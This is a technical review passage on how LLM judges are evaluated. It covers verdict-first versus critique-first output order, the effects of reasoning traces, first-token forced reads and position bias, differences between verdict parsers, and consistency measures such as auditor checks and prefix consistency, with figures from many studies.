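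A judge can be consistent without being accurate. One that always preferred the longer answer would never contradict itself when the answers swapped places, but it would often be wrong. Across 13 judges, those that contradicted themselves more often also made more errors on questions with known answers (rank correlation 0.89). This correlation doesn't show that removing the explanation from one judge makes its verdicts less accurate, which would need a separate test against labels.

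Laddha and colleagues asked judges to mark a student model's solution correct or incorrect, given the question and a reference answer. The questions came from eight benchmarks in maths, science and general reasoning, and software labelled each solution by checking its final answer. The researchers tested 13 open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as judges under two output limits. With a limit of 10 tokens, the judge had to answer in a single word. With 8,192, it reasoned step by step before giving the verdict.

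Seven judges did better with the longer limit and six with the shorter one. The median judge gained 0.25 percentage points from reasoning. That figure hides a split by size:

- All four judges with fewer than 2 billion parameters did better with reasoning. The gains ran from 1.9 points to 22.4 points, the largest being LLaMA-3.2-1B's rise from 43.2% to 65.5%.
- The five judges with 3 to 7 billion parameters were mixed. Qwen2.5-7B gained 9.2 points from reasoning, while two others lost less than a point.
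- All four judges with 8 billion parameters or more did better with the one-word verdict, by 1.5 to 3.1 points. Phi-4, the largest gainer at 14 billion, scored 89.6% with 10 tokens and 87.2% with 8,192.

Each figure rests on 64,824 judgements, so the standard error near 89% is about 0.12 points. Chance can't explain a gap like Phi-4's, but the difference between the prompts might. The short prompt told the judge to focus only on the final answer, which is all the software checked. A judge that works through the whole solution could find a faulty step and reject a solution with the right final answer. That verdict would count as wrong, even though a teacher might agree with the judge.

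### Judges with a reasoning trace

A reasoning judge writes its trace before any part of the visible answer. If *t* is the trace, the probability of a verdict-first output is

$$p(t, v, c \mid x) = p(t \mid x)\, p(v \mid x, t)\, p(c \mid x, t, v)$$

The verdict *v* comes before the visible critique *c*, but it depends on the trace. If the judge works through the hospital item in its trace and ends with "so the criterion isn't met", it will almost certainly print "false" whether the verdict field comes first or second. Even with the verdict first, the computation here is closer to critique-first, with the trace serving as the critique.

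Laddha and colleagues could test three of their models, all versions of Phi-4 trained for reasoning, only with the longer token limit. These models always produce a reasoning trace, and with a limit of 10 tokens they used all 10 on the trace and never reached a verdict.

The visible order could still affect the verdict. A trace may end without reaching a verdict, in which case the visible critique could determine it. A prompt that asks for the verdict first might also lead the model to write a different trace. Neither Laddha and colleagues nor the other researchers in this comparison varied the visible order in a reasoning judge. A study could do this by saving a trace, having the judge continue from it in both orders, and counting how often the verdict differs. Repeating the test with a new trace for each prompt would then show whether the prompt changes the trace.

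*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on the trace itself. It tested three small Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) with thinking mode on and off, using the same prompts. The models judged pairs of responses from RewardBench, where one response in each pair is labelled as better, and saw each pair in both orders. Guessing would score 50%.

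Thinking raised average accuracy over the four RewardBench categories by about 10 points at every size. For the largest model, the gain varied enormously by category:

| Category | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% |

On the hard chat items, thinking corrected 57% of the verdicts that were wrong without it, but also made 7% of the right ones wrong. Some of these changes are probably sampling noise, since both modes used random sampling and rerunning either one would also change some verdicts.

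Extra computation alone doesn't seem to be enough to make verdicts much more accurate. Jayarao and colleagues also sampled several judgements without thinking and combined them. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this tripled the computation and added 0.9 points, while thinking added 10.5 points for 1.8 times the computation. This fits the argument that a judge benefits from working in sequence, because each step of a trace can use the steps before it, whereas separate short judgements can't use each other's results.

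Turning thinking on probably increased waiting times by more than the factor of 1.8. With thinking off, most of the computation goes into reading the prompt, which a model can do in parallel. Turning thinking on raised the computation spent on writing output, which has to happen one token at a time, by a factor of 3.6 to 7.3 depending on the category.

The gain also doesn't measure the difference between reasoning and a bare verdict, because the 4-billion-parameter model evidently wrote some kind of explanation even without thinking. The researchers estimate that it spent between 18% and 30% as much computation on its output as on its prompt. Their formulas assign roughly the same computation to each output token and prompt token, so the outputs must have been about 18% to 30% as long as the prompts. Since each prompt contained a question and two full answers, an output of that length would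 be too long for a verdict alone. If the explanation came before the verdict, the experiment compares a short critique with a long trace, and the benefit over a true verdict-first judge could be larger than 10 points.

Longer traces seem to help larger models too, but less. Feng and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, at low, medium and high effort, and reported that its verdicts became slightly more consistent as effort rose.

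### The comparisons side by side

The first three rows below compare the two orders. The others remove the critique or the reasoning.

| Study | Judge | Task and reference | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Lee | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | Ratings of summaries and chat replies, against human ratings | Critique-first higher on 7 of 8 qualities, by 0.046 in *r* on average | No significant difference, according to the researchers |
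| Zhu and colleagues | JudgeLM, 7 billion parameters | Answer pairs, against GPT-4's judgements | About the same in either order | One small fine-tuned judge |
| Macocco and colleagues | OLMo2-32B-IT | Short texts scored 0 to 2, against the researchers' scores | Verdict-first agreed better | Size of the difference not given |
| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | A range of general LLMs | Answer pairs, no labels | Most less consistent without an explanation | Measures consistency, not accuracy |
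| Laddha and colleagues | 13 open models, 0.6 to 14 billion | Marking solutions with a reference answer, against a software check | Reasoning better for 7 judges, one-word verdict for 6 | Standard error about 0.12 points near 89%, but the prompts differed |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6 to 4 billion | RewardBench pairs, against its labels | Thinking better by about 10 points at each size | Judges without thinking probably still wrote a short explanation |

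### Why the results differ

The last two rows look contradictory, because they include the same three Qwen3 models. For these models, Laddha and colleagues also turned thinking mode on for the long limit, so both experiments measure the effect of a trace. The gains are very different:

| Qwen3 model | RewardBench, no reference answer | Marking solutions, with a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 51.9% → 62.0% | 67.9% → 76.4% |
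| 1.7 billion | 67.6% → 77.9% | 84.1% → 86.0% |
| 4 billion | 79.1% → 89.7% | 87.6% → 87.8% |

The reference answer probably explains much of this. A judge that can see the right answer to a maths problem only has to check whether the student's answer matches it. Without the reference, the judge has to work out the answer itself, which it can't do step by step in a one-word verdict.

Jayarao and colleagues tested part of this by giving the judges a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and leaving thinking off. The 4-billion model's average rose from 79.1% to 85.3%, more than half of what thinking had added. The 1.7-billion model got about a third of the benefit, and the smallest model got slightly worse, perhaps because it couldn't use the reference. The researchers didn't report results for thinking and a reference together, so their results don't show how much reasoning adds once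 the answer is available. Laddha and colleagues' results suggest that it adds very little for the 4-billion model, at least on average.

The average hides large differences between tasks. On maths, the one-word verdict was more accurate for eight of Laddha and colleagues' 13 judges. On general reasoning, the longer limit was more accurate for eight of the 13, even though the judges had reference answers for those tasks too. With the longer limit, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a benchmark that involves working out what a pronoun refers to. The researchers suggest that a judge can settle a maths item by matching a number or a symbol, while common-sense questions take more thought. But the judge could presumably match the student's choice to the reference on WinoGrande as well, so their explanation doesn't fully account for the gain.

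Task difficulty is the best-supported possible explanation. In Jayarao and colleagues' experiment, the same model with the same prompt gained 1 point from thinking on ordinary chat and almost 19 on hard chat, as we would expect if the extra computation helps. Difficulty may also help explain why the two main results on order differ. ChatGPT benefited most from writing the critique first when rating how well a reply uses its background facts, which takes more checking than spotting a topic in a short text. But no one has tested one judge on both tasks in both orders.

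Clear criteria may reduce the need for a critique too. Jayarao and colleagues found that on the safety category of RewardBench, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 95.3% with a detailed rubric and no thinking, compared with 87.7% with thinking and no rubric. The rubric also beat thinking for the 1.7-billion model, but not for the smallest one. Feng and colleagues found that judges contradicted themselves 16% less often when they wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every pair. A critique may therefore help partly by settling what the judge is looking for. If so, it would help less in this way when the prompt already specifies a single criterion, as in rubric grading, though it could still help the judge apply a criterion that is hard to check.

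The effect of the judge's strength is less clear. In Laddha and colleagues' results, reasoning made the smallest judges more accurate and the largest ones less accurate, which doesn't fit Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that critiques mislead weaker judges. It is consistent with the break-even formula from the previous section. LLaMA-3.2-1B was right only 43% of the time with a one-word verdict, so even fairly poor reasoning could improve its accuracy. Phi-4 was already right almost 90% of the time, so reasoning had few errors to correct and many correct verdicts it could change. Jayarao and colleagues, however, found about the same gain at all three model sizes. The pattern in Laddha and colleagues' results may depend on having a reference answer, which makes one-word verdicts unusually accurate for any judge that can use it.

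A judge that does well on one kind of task doesn't always do well on another. Phi-4 was the best of Laddha and colleagues' judges at marking solutions but came ninth at scoring open-ended conversations, where its scores had a rank correlation of 0.21 with those of much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning came first, with 0.57. Reasoning may matter more for judging open-ended quality than for judging whether answers are right, but the evidence is weak at best, because the two models also had different training and the test used only 80 conversations.

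Differences in wording affect every comparison here except the one between thinking modes. Reversing the order in a prompt always changes some words, but researchers could write several versions of each prompt and check whether the gap between the orders is larger than the gap between versions of the same order. Chiang and Lee came closest when they added different opening instructions to their prompts. They found that asking for an explanation still beat asking only for a score, but they didn't use these variations to determine which order was better.

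## Does the first token really carry the verdict?

The first token usually carries the verdict, but some judges start by reasoning even when the prompt asks only for a verdict. Evaluation software can still extract a verdict from the first position of such an output, but that verdict mostly reflects which response came first in the prompt. The format can also change without anyone noticing. A model may write JSON fields in the wrong order, or a parser may count a verdict that the judge later contradicted.

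### Three ways to obtain a verdict

The obvious method is to generate and parse. The judge writes its full output, and software searches the text for a verdict. If the software finds none, it can prompt the judge again or let the judge continue writing.

The cheaper method that some evaluators use generates no text and records the likelier verdict token at the first output position. If the allowed verdicts are X and Y, the recorded verdict is

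$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_{v \in \{X,\, Y\}} p(v \mid x)$$

The third method, constrained decoding, lets the judge write but blocks any token that would break a required format. The software sets the probability of each illegal token to zero and rescales the rest. If only X and Y are legal at the first position, the new probability of X is

$$p'(X) = \frac{p(X)}{p(X) + p(Y)}$$

Suppose a judge is about to reason, and gives "To" a probability of 0.60, "Let" 0.30, X 0.03, Y 0.01 and all other tokens combined 0.06. With generate-and-parse, the judge would probably write "To compare these responses" and reach a verdict later. Comparing only the probabilities of X and Y returns X and ignores the other 96% of the probability. Constrained decoding at temperature 0 also returns X, and rescaling raises X's probability to 75%, which makes the judge look fairly confident.

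Both shortcuts produce a forced read, which takes the more likely of the allowed verdict tokens at the first position, even if the judge would have written something else there. They therefore record a verdict even when the judge has not yet reached one.

### How often judges open with a verdict

Villuri and colleagues measured how much this matters for five open-weight judges. The judges compared pairs of responses from JudgeBench (620 pairs, mostly technical questions) and LLMBar (419 pairs, mostly short instruction-following tasks). Each judge saw every pair in both orders, under a prompt that ended "Answer with exactly one character". The researchers switched off thinking mode in the Qwen3 models.

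They compared the forced read with the verdict that the same judge reached when it could write up to 500 tokens. If their parser found no verdict, they generated again with a limit of 1,500. They counted a pair as compliant if the judge's most likely first token, out of its whole vocabulary, was a verdict token in both orders. First-token compliance is the share of pairs that pass this test. These are eight of their ten conditions:

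| Judge | Benchmark | Verdict tokens | First-token compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | LLMBar | X/Y | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 0.998 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | JudgeBench | X/Y | 0.971 |
| Qwen3-4B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 0.885 |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 1/2 | 0.676 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 0.663 |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | A/B | 0.661 |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 0.506 |

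Qwen3-8B always opened with a verdict on LLMBar, but did so for only about half of the JudgeBench pairs. Changing the verdict tokens from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised its compliance by 17 points. Compliance didn't rise steadily with model size, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did better than both the smaller and the larger Qwen3 model.

A model's compliance rate, the share of cases in which its first token is valid, can't be carried over from one study to another. Villuri and colleagues note that Silvia Cappelletti and colleagues (2025) found a valid first token in only 9.5% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B under a multiple-choice prompt. The same model scored 99.8% in Villuri and colleagues' study.

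### One pair in both orders

The main measure in the experiment is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the judge's preference reverses when the responses swap places. Take two responses, R1 and R2. In the first order, X stands for R1 and Y for R2. In the second, X stands for R2 and Y for R1. There are four possible results:

| Verdict in first order | Verdict in second order | Responses preferred | Flip? |
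|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | R1, then R2 | Yes |
| Y | Y | R2, then R1 | Yes |
| X | Y | R1 both times | No |
| Y | X | R2 both times | No |

With two allowed verdicts and no ties, a flip means that the judge chose the same position twice. One flip doesn't prove position bias, because a judge that guessed at random would flip half the time. A flip rate far above 50% suggests that the judge is choosing by position.

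Villuri and colleagues pooled 924 non-compliant pairs. The forced read flipped on 829 of them (89.7%), while the generated verdict flipped on 439 (47.5%). The 95% interval for the difference is 36.5 to 46.7 percentage points. On 827 of the 829 pairs where the forced read flipped, it picked the response shown first in each order.

The generated verdicts were also unreliable on these pairs, since their flip rate of 47.5% is close to what guessing would give. That helps explain why the forced read hardly changed accuracy. On pairs that a judge can't decide, a forced read that always picked the first response would be right in one of the two orders, so it would score 50% with a flip rate of 100%. Random guessing would also score about 50%, but with a flip rate of about 50%.

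The two methods had identical accuracy in four of the ten conditions and differed by more than a point in only three, with a largest difference of 6.7 points. Villuri and colleagues conclude that forced reads mislead people who audit a judge far more than people who use one. This holds if the better response is equally likely to come first or second. Forced reads would distort a leaderboard more if it always showed a reference answer first, because they would keep favouring the reference on undecided pairs.

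### Opening with one letter and concluding with the other

Even a compliant first token can differ from the judge's conclusion. For four of the judges, Villuri and colleagues took 300 compliant pairs each and compared the opening letter with the final verdict in the generated text:

| Judge | Pairs with a final verdict | Conclusion contradicts opening letter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 271 | 15 (5.5%) |
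| Phi-3.5-mini | 257 | 14 (5.4%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 285 | 8 (2.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 300 | 0 (0.0%) |

In a typical case the judge opened with X, kept writing despite the instruction to give one character, and concluded that response Y was better. A forced read records X, as does any software that stops the judge after one token. The researchers don't report whether the opening letter or the conclusion was right more often, so these reversals can't show whether the extra text improved the verdict.

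A judge can reliably put its verdict first and still contradict itself. Phi-3.5-mini opened with a verdict on 97.1% of JudgeBench pairs but contradicted itself about as often as Qwen3-4B. Villuri and colleagues found no correlation between the two rates, though four judges are too few to settle the question.

### Generating only where needed

They suggest a compromise in which the software checks the judge's most likely first token and records it if it is a verdict token. Otherwise, the judge generates a full output. The software checks each order of a pair separately, so a pair may need zero, one or two full generations.

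Over all ten conditions, this procedure generated 1,678 outputs instead of 11,596, or 85.5% fewer. In the least compliant condition (Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench with X and Y), the reduction was 58.9%, and the measured flip rate was 51.1%, compared with 73.1% with forced reads. Computation falls by a smaller percentage than the number of outputs because the judge still reads every prompt. The procedure also keeps the opening letter when the judge would have gone on to contradict it, so it is wrong on up to 5.5% of compliant pairs.

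The experiment has several limits:

- All 924 pairs in the pooled comparison come from Qwen3 models. Phi-3.5-mini had only 18 non-compliant pairs and Llama-3.1-8B had one, too few to analyse, so the comparison leaves them out.
- No judge had more than 8 billion parameters. The researchers say that frontier judges behind an API don't expose the values needed for the test.
- The parser relied on phrases such as "the answer is X", so it may have missed or misread some conclusions.
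- In 88 cases the judge gave no verdict even within 1,500 tokens, and the comparison excludes them.

Villuri and colleagues also found no published position-bias figure that came from forced reads, so they aren't correcting a known error. But the method is in use in AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for chat models, which calculates its main win rate from the probabilities of a single output token. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting first-token compliance, how the verdict was read, and which tokens counted as verdicts. Measuring compliance requires only one pass over each prompt and no labels.

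### When one token isn't the whole verdict

The first token of a valid verdict can be useless on its own. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored answers from 0 to 100. The researchers considered calculating each score from the probabilities at the first position, but a test showed that the first token was nearly always a single digit, so a coherence score of 85 would have become 8. The software would then have rejected every answer for falling below the study's minimum coherence score, without reporting an error. The researchers used constrained decoding to get complete scores instead.

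Software also needs a rule for which tokens count as a verdict. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a rule that accepted any token starting with "no" matched 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Gemma 3, an open model, including "November". The mistake had little effect on how well the judges' probabilities separated two classes of answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, switching to exact matching changed the score by at most 0.0011. Presumably the judges rarely gave "November" much probability at that position.

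Reading the probabilities later in the output causes a different problem, because the chosen verdict can take nearly all the probability. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had judges decide whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. It also examined whether "conflicting" had been a close second when a judge wrongly picked a side. In 279 outputs from gpt-oss-120b, the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. "Conflicting" ranked second only once.

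The required format put the reasoning before the verdict, so the verdict token copied a decision the judge had already written down. Its probability therefore carries almost no information about how uncertain the judge was before it wrote the reasoning. In a verdict-first output, the verdict token comes before any written reasoning, so its probability can be more informative, provided the judge was going to write a verdict there.

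### Field order

A prompt that asks for the critique first may still get a verdict-first output. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested whether judges followed four output formats. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put their verdict in double brackets or included the requested JSON. Judges did not consistently follow the instruction to place the verdict at the end.

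An older experiment shows how JSON can hide a change in the order of the reason and the answer. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked models to return a reason followed by an answer. One task was to join the last letters of several words, which is easier to do step by step. In JSON mode, a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason in every response on this task. Its output was still valid and contained both fields, but the model had answered without working through the problem. It also did much worse than when the prompt asked for JSON but decoding was unconstrained.

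This wasn't a judging task, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is now very old. JSON mode also did about as well as free text, or better, on several classification tasks. Still, the result shows that a critique-first format can become verdict-first without the software reporting an error. Developers can check for this in the raw text, since the order may be lost once a program reads the fields into named variables.

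Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini in a newer setting that makes its output follow a JSON schema, a list of required fields and their types. On the last-letter task, the model scored 86.1% with the schema, 76.0% in JSON mode and 83.1% in free text. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of field order, because the settings constrain the output in other ways too.

Constrained decoding still allows a judge to write its critique first if the schema puts the critique before the verdict. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) first had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge pairs in free text, and about 24% of its outputs had no readable verdict. The judge sometimes hit its 4,096-token limit before finishing, which Ayyagari attributes to repetitive text caused partly by an unusually small reasoning budget. Requiring an explanation field followed by a verdict field reduced failures to almost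 zero.

The effect of structured output on position bias therefore depends on what the structure requires. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark paper, states that structured output reduces position bias. Villuri and colleagues' results suggest that it increases the bias when the structure requires a verdict at the start of the output and the judge isn't ready to give one. Their experiment doesn't show what happens when a schema allows a critique before the verdict.

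### What the parser counts

A parser can change which verdict counts after the judge has written its output. NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo Gym, its software for calculating training rewards, includes a judge that decides whether a model helped with a safe request or wrongly refused it. The prompt asks for analysis first and then a label on a new line, either COMPLIED or REFUSED, but the parser takes whichever label appears first, even if it appears in the analysis.

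Suppose the judge writes that a bare apology would count as REFUSED, explains that this reply answered the question, and ends with COMPLIED. The parser records a refusal and gives a reward of 0 instead of 1. If it finds neither label, the reward is 0.5. This may be rare, but NVIDIA doesn't report how often a judge mentions a label before its final verdict. The documentation advises removing the reasoning trace before parsing, which would also stop the parser from picking up labels there.

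Laddha and colleagues used a different rule in SLMJury, their study of small judges. Their parser looks for a verdict in six kinds of text, starting with the most explicit:

1. A verdict in a box, the format that the longer prompt requested.
2. A verdict in bold.
3. A labelled verdict, such as "verdict: correct".
4. A verdict at the start of the output or as its whole first line.
5. A sentence such as "the solution is correct".
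6. The last use of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text.

If several verdicts appear in the same form, the last one counts. But a more explicit form always takes priority, so a boxed verdict at the start overrides a plain sentence at the end. The last rule lets the parser extract a verdict from badly formatted outputs, but the verdict can be wrong. If a critique gave no clear verdict and ended by saying that the student's first step was correct, the parser could mark the whole solution as correct.

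*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of judges in seven languages, parses verdicts more strictly. Its parser accepts several ways of writing A, B or a tie, but never infers a verdict from free text. A labelled rationale can't override a verdict that comes before it, and conflicting decisions make the output invalid. The main score counts invalid verdicts as errors.

Here is an invented output that contradicts itself:

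```text
Verdict: A
Rationale: Response A gives the wrong year, and Response B gives
the right one. Therefore, Response B is better.
```

Each parser expects its own labels, so assume that the first line is in the form it recognises. All three record A. NeMo Gym's rule takes the first label, SLMJury's ranks an explicit verdict above a concluding sentence, and PRIMEAPE's doesn't let the rationale override the verdict. Now suppose the judge adds one more line, "Verdict: B", in the same form as the first. The parsers no longer agree:

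| Parser rule | Ends with the rationale | Adds a second verdict, B |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Gym: first label counts | A | A |
| SLMJury: last verdict in the most explicit form counts | A | B |
| PRIMEAPE: rationale can't override, conflicts are invalid | A | Invalid |

Under SLMJury's rule, the critique can affect the recorded verdict because the judge wrote B after it. A study of verdict-first judging should therefore keep the first verdict and report any later reversal separately. When a prompt asks for the critique first, the last verdict is usually the intended one, and the first may be a passing remark.

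Rejecting contradictory outputs avoids having to choose, but a strict parser loses data. When Mikhailov and colleagues asked 12 judges for rationales and verdicts on five criteria at once, an average of 81.0% of outputs followed the format exactly. Their parser accepted some variations and recovered 92.2% of the verdicts. For Phi-4-mini, it recovered only 78.3%, so more than a fifth of that judge's verdicts counted as errors regardless of their content.

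## How is agreement between the verdict and the later reasoning measured?

The usual measure is critique–verdict consistency, the share of outputs in which another model finds that the critique supports the verdict. A high figure doesn't show that the critique explains the verdict, because the judge might generate an equally good critique for the opposite verdict. Researchers can also regenerate part of the output, insert the opposite verdict, or compare the verdicts a judge gives when the verdict comes first with those it gives when the critique comes first.

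An invented judge will serve as the example throughout. It grades 100 rubric items verdict-first, returning true on 60 and false on 40, and 80 of its verdicts are right. These are its results:

| Test | Items out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Auditor finds that the critique supports the verdict | 92 |
| Verdict survives regenerating the last quarter of the output | 100 |
| Same test, with the opening verdict removed | 90 |
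| Critique supports the opposite verdict after a researcher inserts it | 88 |
| Verdict-first and critique-first runs agree | 84 |
| Two verdict-first runs agree | 90 |
| Two critique-first runs agree | 86 |

### Checking the critique against the verdict

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the auditor. For each judgement, it received the response, the criterion, the critique and the verdict, and decided whether the critique logically supported the verdict. If *a*ᵢ is 1 when the auditor says yes and 0 when it says no, and *C* is the set of judgements that it successfully audited, then

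$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i \in C} a_i$$

The auditor's prompt gave these rules for true-or-false verdicts:

- A true verdict is consistent only if the critique supports every required part of the criterion.
- A false verdict is consistent if the critique identifies at least one required part as missing, contradicted or insufficient.
- The pair is inconsistent if the critique contradicts the verdict, fails to justify it, or is too vague to support it.

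Under these rules, a critique has to cover more to support a true verdict than a false one. Suppose a criterion requires a response to give a drug's dose and warn about side effects. "It never mentions side effects" is enough to support false, but a critique that supports true has to cover both the dose and the warning. A judge that returns false more often could therefore score higher even if its critiques are no better. Short critiques are also more likely to fail after a true verdict, which matters because the verdict-first prompt specified a brief justification.

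The auditor checks whether the critique fits the verdict, and a consistent pair can still be wrong. For example, if a reply says to stay at home, but the judge marks the hospital criterion true and writes that the reply told the user to go to hospital, the critique still supports the verdict. An auditor that sees the reply might mark the pair inconsistent anyway. For scores from 0 to 10, the auditor's prompt included an explicit instruction not to mark a pair inconsistent just because the auditor would have graded the answer differently.

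When the verdict and the critique disagree, the type of failure depends on which came first. A critique-first judge has failed to follow its own reasoning, while a verdict-first judge has failed to defend a verdict it had already written. Zhang and colleagues found higher consistency for verdict-first judges in most of their settings, but that could simply be because defending a verdict is easier than drawing one from a critique.

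A critique may support its verdict but leave out what determined it. *The Stability Trap* (2026) tested judges that checked whether outputs followed instructions. Their verdicts were over 99% stable across repeated runs, but the reasons they cited varied widely. On one simple structural check, the stability score for the reasons was only 71.9%. If a judge gives different reasons for the same verdict each time, all of its critiques could pass an audit of whether they support the verdict, but they are unlikely to all be full accounts of why the judge reached it.

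### When the auditor is wrong

Suppose 90 of the invented judge's 100 critiques support their verdicts. The auditor accepts 88 of those 90 and 4 of the 10 that don't. The measured consistency is 92%, close to the true 90%, even though the auditor missed 4 of the 10 mismatches and 2 of the 8 pairs it flagged were consistent.

If *s* is the true share of supporting critiques, *a* the share of those that the auditor accepts, and *b* the share of unsupportive critiques that it accepts, the reported consistency is

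$$as + b(1 - s)$$

If *a* and *b* are the same for both orders, auditor error shrinks the measured difference between the orders. If *a* and *b* differ, as they might if one order produces longer critiques that are easier to audit, the error could make the orders look different when they aren't. Researchers can estimate *a* and *b* by having people label a sample of critiques from each order.

Zhang and colleagues' formula does not correct for auditor error. Their auditor, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the three models whose majority vote set the gold labels, and it graded the models they trained. A systematic error in its judgments could therefore affect the consistency scores, the accuracy scores and the training results at once.

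Running an LLM auditor twice gives a rough measure of its reliability. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used an LLM to classify flaws in chains of reasoning, then repeated the classification on 200 of them. For 184 chains (92%), the two runs agreed on whether the reasoning contained false premises. One of the two answers must be wrong for each of the other 16, so at least 4% of the 400 answers were errors. Repetition can't reveal mistakes that the auditor makes every time.

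The less common label was less reliable. One run labelled 45 chains as free of false premises and 155 as containing them. The other run gave a different label to 12 of the 45 but only 4 of the 155. If auditors of critiques behave similarly, their "inconsistent" labels will be the less reliable ones, because most critiques are consistent.

With a stricter format, software can check agreement without a second model as auditor. In one test in *Cherry-pick Override*, the judge listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving its verdict. When a judge wrongly picked a side on conflicting evidence, software could check whether it had listed any evidence against that side. Two open-weight judges had listed such evidence in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37 cases, and the other judges did so more often. This check relies on the judge to sort the evidence correctly, and asking for the lists may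 change how the judge behaves.

### Prefix consistency

Another approach is to keep the beginning of a model's reasoning, regenerate the rest, and measure how often the original answer reappears. This rate is called prefix consistency. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* for maths and science problems, as an improvement on majority voting, which takes the most common of a model's many answers to the same problem.

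Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes a reasoning trace *y*ᵢ that ends in an answer *a*ᵢ.
2. Software keeps the first ⌈τ|*y*ᵢ|⌉ tokens, where |*y*ᵢ| is the length of the trace and τ is the fraction to keep. The main experiments used τ = 0.75.
3. The model continues from the cut and reaches a new answer *ã*ᵢ.
4. Each answer *a* gets a score of 1 if it appears both times, ½ if it appears once and 0 if it doesn't appear:

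$$c_i(a) = \frac{\mathbb{I}[a_i = a] + \mathbb{I}[\tilde a_i = a]}{2}$$

Iwase and colleagues then used the scores to weight votes, trying the score itself, its square and its cube. With the cube, an answer that appears both times counts eight times as much as one that appears once.

Suppose a model answers a problem five times, giving 12 twice and 15 three times, so a majority vote picks 15. After regeneration, both 12s stay 12, while the 15s become 15, 12 and 20. With cubed scores, 12 receives 1 + 1 + ⅛ = 2.125 votes and 15 receives 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, so 12 wins.

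Checking whether an answer reappears helps if right answers reappear more often than wrong ones. Iwase and colleagues tested five reasoning models with 9 to 120 billion parameters on four benchmarks, and right answers reappeared more often in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science problems, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66.0% of its right answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones. For Nemotron2-9B, the gap was much smaller (45.0% against 37.5%).

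With one regeneration per trace, the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one, counting ties as half, is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{r_C - r_W}{2}$$

That gives 0.72 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.54 for Nemotron2-9B, where 0.5 is chance. In 15 of the 20 combinations, prefix consistency predicted correctness better than the alternatives, which used token probabilities or the model's stated confidence.

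Iwase and colleagues also proved a result for problems with two possible answers. Given enough traces, a majority vote finds the right answer only if the model gives it more than half the time. The weighted vote finds it if the model gives it more often than

$$\frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

With GPT-OSS-120B's rates, this threshold would be about 25%. The figure is only an illustration, because the rates are averages over problems with more than two possible answers.

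The weighted vote came within 1% of majority voting's full improvement over a single answer, using a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens and up to 21 times fewer. The gains in accuracy were smaller. With a budget of a million tokens, GPT-OSS-20B went from 52.3% to 53.7% on FrontierScience-Olympiad. Nemotron3-30B needed more tokens than with majority voting on one maths benchmark, where its single answers were already right 90.2% of the time, which left little to gain.

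The reproduction rates depend on where the software cuts the trace. On AIME 2025, a maths competition, keeping 25% of each trace instead of 75% lowered GPT-OSS-20B's *r*_C from 87.8% to 73.0% and its *r*_W from 42.6% to 17.1%. A reproduction rate is therefore hard to interpret without the cut point. A stable answer can also be wrong. GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 61.7% of its wrong answers on the same competition. The method also requires a visible trace, which many commercial models hide.

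### Why verdict-first outputs always pass

No published study appears to have used prefix consistency on an LLM judge. On verdict-first outputs, the original method would tell researchers nothing. If the verdict ends at token *k* of an output *y*, any later cut keeps it:

$$\lceil \tau |y| \rceil \ge k \;\Rightarrow\; \tilde v = v$$

Suppose an output is 80 tokens long and the verdict ends at token 8. A cut at 75% keeps the first 60 tokens, including the verdict, so every continuation has the same verdict, provided that the parser counts the first verdict and the cut doesn't fall inside a hidden or visible reasoning trace. The invented judge scores 100 out of 100, even though 20 of its verdicts are wrong.

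Both reproduction rates are then 1. With these values, the formulas above give a 0.5 chance of ranking a right verdict above a wrong one. They also give a voting threshold of one half, so the weighted vote becomes an ordinary majority vote.

One way to make the test informative is to have the judge restate its verdict at the end and count that verdict, which can change when the judge regenerates the critique. But the opening verdict is still in the text, so a judge that copies it will score 100%.

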